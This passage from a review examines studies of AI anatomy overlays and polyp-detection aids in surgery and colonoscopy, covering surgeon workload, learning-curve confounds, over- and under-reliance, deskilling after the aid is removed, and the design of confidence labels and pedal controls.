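One likely reason is that checking the overlay takes work, although some checks will catch a mistake. A surgeon who might have identified the sella at a glance instead presses a pedal, compares the outline with the tissue, perhaps reads the confidence score, and has to resolve any disagreement.

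Trainees may also have been learning. Cognitive load theory divides workload into the difficulty of the task, the load from the surroundings or a poor display, and the effort of getting better at the task. A hospital would want to reduce the load from the display but not the effort of learning. A total score combines them, but the separate ratings could help tell them apart, since a rise in distraction would be more worrying than a rise in mental demand alone.

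Extra work does no harm while the surgeon has attention to spare. Suppose an operation takes up 60% of a surgeon's attention and an AI overlay another 15%. The surgeon can manage both, and the overlay helps. If sudden bleeding then demands a further 30%, the total is 90% without the overlay and 105% with it. The same overlay could therefore make an emergency harder to handle. The surgeon can switch it off, but has to think of doing so during the emergency.

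Simulations are poorly suited to measuring how often that would happen. Mistakes on a practice model hurt nobody, so surgeons probably feel less stress and experiment more freely. Simulations also can't show whether patients have fewer complications, or how surgeons behave after months of use, when the novelty has gone. A trial in patients can answer some of these questions. MedPath lists one in which 10 surgeons or fellows will remove 50 gallbladders, some with live AI guidance and some without. Its main outcome is whether they achieve the Critical View of Safety, a clear view of the structures they are about to cut.

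### Low workload scores without a comparison

In the stomach-surgery study from Zhang and colleagues, NASA-TLX workload scores averaged 26.7 out of 100 over 15 live operations with AI. The researchers conclude that the system did not substantially add to the surgeons' mental burden. But they did not collect scores from operations without the system, so the study cannot show whether the AI raised or lowered workload.

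The score supports the more modest claim that the chief surgeons who filled in the questionnaire did not find operating with the system overwhelming. But a low average can still be higher than it would have been without the AI. The London team could not have detected the increase if they had run only the AI half of their simulation trial.

In the later London study in patients, Khan and colleagues reviewed video of the operating room rather than using a workload questionnaire. They counted the times the lead surgeon was significantly distracted or the team's work was disrupted, and found none in six operations. This method can detect a surgeon who stops to look at the wrong screen, but not one who is concentrating harder than usual.

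### Faster hernia repairs in Japan

In *Intraoperative real-time recognition of dissectible layers by artificial intelligence*, Mita, Mineta and colleagues (2026) studied operating time in patients having keyhole repair of a groin hernia. In this operation, the surgeon has to separate layers of tissue without damaging nerves, blood vessels or the duct that carries sperm. Loose connective tissue shows where the layers can be separated safely. EUREKAα, a version of Eureka that Japan approved in April 2024, coloured this tissue light blue on the live video. Unlike the London surgeons, the surgeon in this study used the video with these markings as the main display.

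One experienced surgeon did all 508 operations. The hospital introduced the system in May 2025, and the study compares the 54 operations from then until December 2025 with the 454 done from February 2020 until the system was introduced.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average operating time, all patients | 48.6 min | 38.6 min |
| Average operating time, 53 matched pairs | 49.2 min | 38.5 min |
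| Complications, all patients | 36 of 454 (7.9%) | 2 of 54 (3.7%) |
| Complications, 53 matched pairs | 2 | 2 |

The difference in time is large and very unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in complications could easily be.

To make the groups more alike, the team paired each patient whose operation used AI with a similar earlier patient, based on 12 characteristics such as age, weight and type of hernia. But all the operations without AI came before all the operations with it, so matching patients cannot separate the effect of the system from the surgeon's growing experience.

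A modest improvement of 3.3 minutes per year by the surgeon and team would be enough to explain the whole 10-minute difference without any AI. This assumes that the operations were spread evenly over each period, which puts the midpoints in September 2022 and at the end of August 2025, about three years apart. Operating times also became much more consistent, with the standard deviation falling from 14.1 to 6.3 minutes. The colouring may have prevented long searches for the right layer, or the team may have settled into a routine.

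Mita and colleagues acknowledge that a learning curve may explain part of the effect. Comparing the operations that used AI with those from the few months before would have reduced this problem. Randomly assigning operations in the same months to use the system or not would have largely removed it.

According to the paper, the system also improved communication. In keyhole surgery, an assistant usually holds the camera and must anticipate where the surgeon will work next. The surgeon pointed out the blue areas to the assistant and sometimes explained them aloud. A shared, visible target plausibly makes instructions easier to follow, but the team did not count instructions or camera corrections, or ask the assistants. The team also did not measure workload, so the surgeon could have worked faster but been more tired.

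In an earlier evaluation, the software found only 53% of the loose tissue that experts had marked, which is another reason for caution. An experienced surgeon can recognize the rest, but a beginner might think the tissue the software missed should be avoided.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means following a system's output when one's own judgment would have been better, and under-reliance means ignoring output that would have improved the decision. Both are behaviors, whereas trust is an attitude, so a surgeon can distrust an outline the system draws and still follow it because nothing better is available.

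*Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from SAGES, an American society of surgeons, warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated systems and accept their output without enough scrutiny. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* describes a less obvious form, in which people fail to act because the system gave no alert. This would be particularly dangerous with the London model, which often failed to outline the carotid arteries, because a surgeon could take a missing outline to mean that no artery was there.

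To measure reliance, researchers need to know what people would have done without the advice. In *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, endoscopists (doctors who examine the bowel with a camera) first diagnosed growths in 504 videos without AI, then saw the same videos with the AI's opinion. They also reported what they thought that opinion was. These reports let researchers distinguish people who rejected the advice from people who misread it, as can happen when the advice changes from frame to frame.

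*Artificial intelligence assisted operative anatomy recognition in endoscopic pituitary surgery* (Khan, Valetopoulou and colleagues, 2024), an early study of the London model, used a similar before-and-after design. Twenty-four participants outlined the sella on six still images. They then saw the model's outline laid over each drawing and could keep or change their own. The table gives Dice scores, which measure how well the drawings matched a reference outline.

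| Group (six people in each) | Alone | With AI | Outlines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 0.662 | 0.789 | 69% |
| Junior trainees | 0.721 | 0.801 | 69% |
| Intermediate trainees | 0.716 | 0.763 | 33% |
| Experts | 0.734 | 0.745 | 39% |

The least experienced people used the AI's advice most and gained most from it, but their scores also fell slightly more often after they saw it. Scores fell on 22% of the students' images, 17% of the experts' and about one image in five overall. These shares are approximate because the paper's counts are not fully consistent. It lists 25 outlines that the students changed, but 32 images on which their scores changed.

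The experts' small gain looks like under-reliance, but it could also reflect how their outlines were scored. The reference outlines came from the same labelling process as the model's training images, so anyone who copied the model would tend to move closer to the reference. The sella also has no sharp edge, and even the two consultants who checked the labels matched each other with a Dice score of only 0.85 on a sample of images. An expert who kept a different outline may therefore have had good reasons. For the same reason, the students' higher scores do not show that a student with AI knows the anatomy better than an expert.

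The study had no group that looked a second time without AI, so some of the improvement could have come from the second look itself. The team also picked clear images, with little blood or blur. Over-reliance is probably a greater risk when the image is poor, because the anatomy is then harder for both the surgeon and the model to identify.

Endoscopy studies provide evidence that doctors sometimes rely too little on AI. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* cites six studies in which doctors using AI performed worse than the AI alone. The doctors must have overruled the AI in some cases where it was right, for reasons the paper describes as poorly understood.

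Surgeons can also accept wrong advice when they have time to think. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes an experiment in which surgeons rated how five language models handled 15 complex heart-surgery cases. After seeing expert answers, the surgeons changed 7.6% of their ratings from favourable to unfavourable and 2.6% the other way, so their more common mistake had been to accept plausible but incorrect reasoning. Reading a written argument is very different from glancing at an outline, but surgeons have less time to find a flaw during an operation.

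### What happens when the aid is removed

A surgeon who has relied on a system for months may perform worse when it fails to start. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* treats trainees' performance after the guidance is removed as the critical test of teaching with AI. The closest evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software has drawn boxes around possible polyps in routine practice for several years.

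The most worrying result comes from a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues, as described in the review *Augmentation or erosion*. It covered 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists did without AI, either in the three months before their centres introduced it or in the three months after. The share in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% before to 22.4% after. The doctors were using AI for other patients during the later period, so they may have got used to waiting for it to mark growths. But the study was not randomised, and the patients or the season could also have affected the result.

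Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The table shows the share of procedures in which the endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
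| 7 inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

In the Norwegian study, the AI helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither they nor the experienced doctors were clearly better or worse once the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Among the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times those before it was introduced (95% interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). The Norwegian result is hard to reconcile with a lasting loss that large, but a smaller one is possible, and the two studies measured different outcomes.

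Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. The Polish team tested doctors who were still switching between procedures with and without AI, while the Norwegian team tested its doctors after the AI had been removed. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may have had little to lose, because the AI had not improved their results. The inexperienced group's last phase came, on average, well over a year after the first, so ordinary practice could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase.

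Learning with AI from the start may even help trainees. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that trainees who had learned with AI did better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies than trainees who had learned without it. The study was retrospective and included only six endoscopists, so differences in talent or teaching could explain the result.

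None of these studies involved surgeons. Looking for polyps is mainly a visual search, whereas an operation also requires decisions about where to cut and how to recover from a mistake. A surgeon who uses an overlay at only two points in an operation, as in London, would also have far less chance to become dependent on it than an endoscopist who has the boxes on throughout every examination.

### Confidence labels, pedals and training

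*Calibrating trust in AI-assisted pituitary surgery* tested whether giving people more information about an AI leads them to trust it less when it is wrong. The team randomly assigned 70 clinicians with experience of pituitary surgery to two versions of an online system, and 64 finished. Participants outlined the sella in six video clips, first alone and then with the option of using the AI's outline. One group saw only the AI's outline, while the other also saw labels showing how reliable each outline was and received an explanation of the model and earlier publications about it. The AI's outlines got steadily worse over the first five clips.

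| | Outline only | Outline, labels and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Median trust when the AI did best (scale of 1 to 7) | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Median trust when the AI did worst | 3.67 | 3.00 |
| Spread of drawing scores when the AI was inaccurate | 0.21 | 0.07 |

Trust fell in both groups as the AI got worse, and it fell further in the group with labels, as a designer would want. But the groups' drawings did not differ significantly in accuracy, whether the AI was at its best or its worst. The spread among the middle half of participants suggests that the labels and explanation made people more consistent and may have prevented some of the worst drawings. The same people received both, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

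The lower trust also carried over to the last clip, which was out of order. This lower trust was reasonable if the AI was still performing poorly, but if its performance had recovered, the extra information could have led people to ignore good advice.

These labels appeared during a quiet exercise on a computer. During surgery, a label is one more thing to read, and it may be wrong. In the live London operations, users rated their trust at a median of 4.3 out of 7, but Khan and colleagues did not test whether the confidence score changed how users acted. They list this among the questions for later studies.

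The evidence for pedal control is mostly about surgeons' preferences. In *Optimising the Usability of AI Driven Augmented Reality Displays of Critical Structures*, 38 neurosurgeons ranked different designs in a web-based prototype. They preferred outlines to filled shapes. They also preferred overlays they could switch on themselves to ones that were always visible or appeared when an instrument came near. Their reasons included clarity and avoiding distraction, but the study did not test whether these designs improved their work.

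The London team used the overlay only at the intended points in the six live operations. This is encouraging, but the pedal may not be the reason, because everyone had also practised on a simulator and been briefed on the system's purpose, how to interpret it and where it was likely to be wrong. The study had no comparison group with an overlay that stayed on, or without the briefing. The team also paid more attention to the device during the first operation and again when carotid outlines were added, so the team's habits may change as the system becomes familiar.
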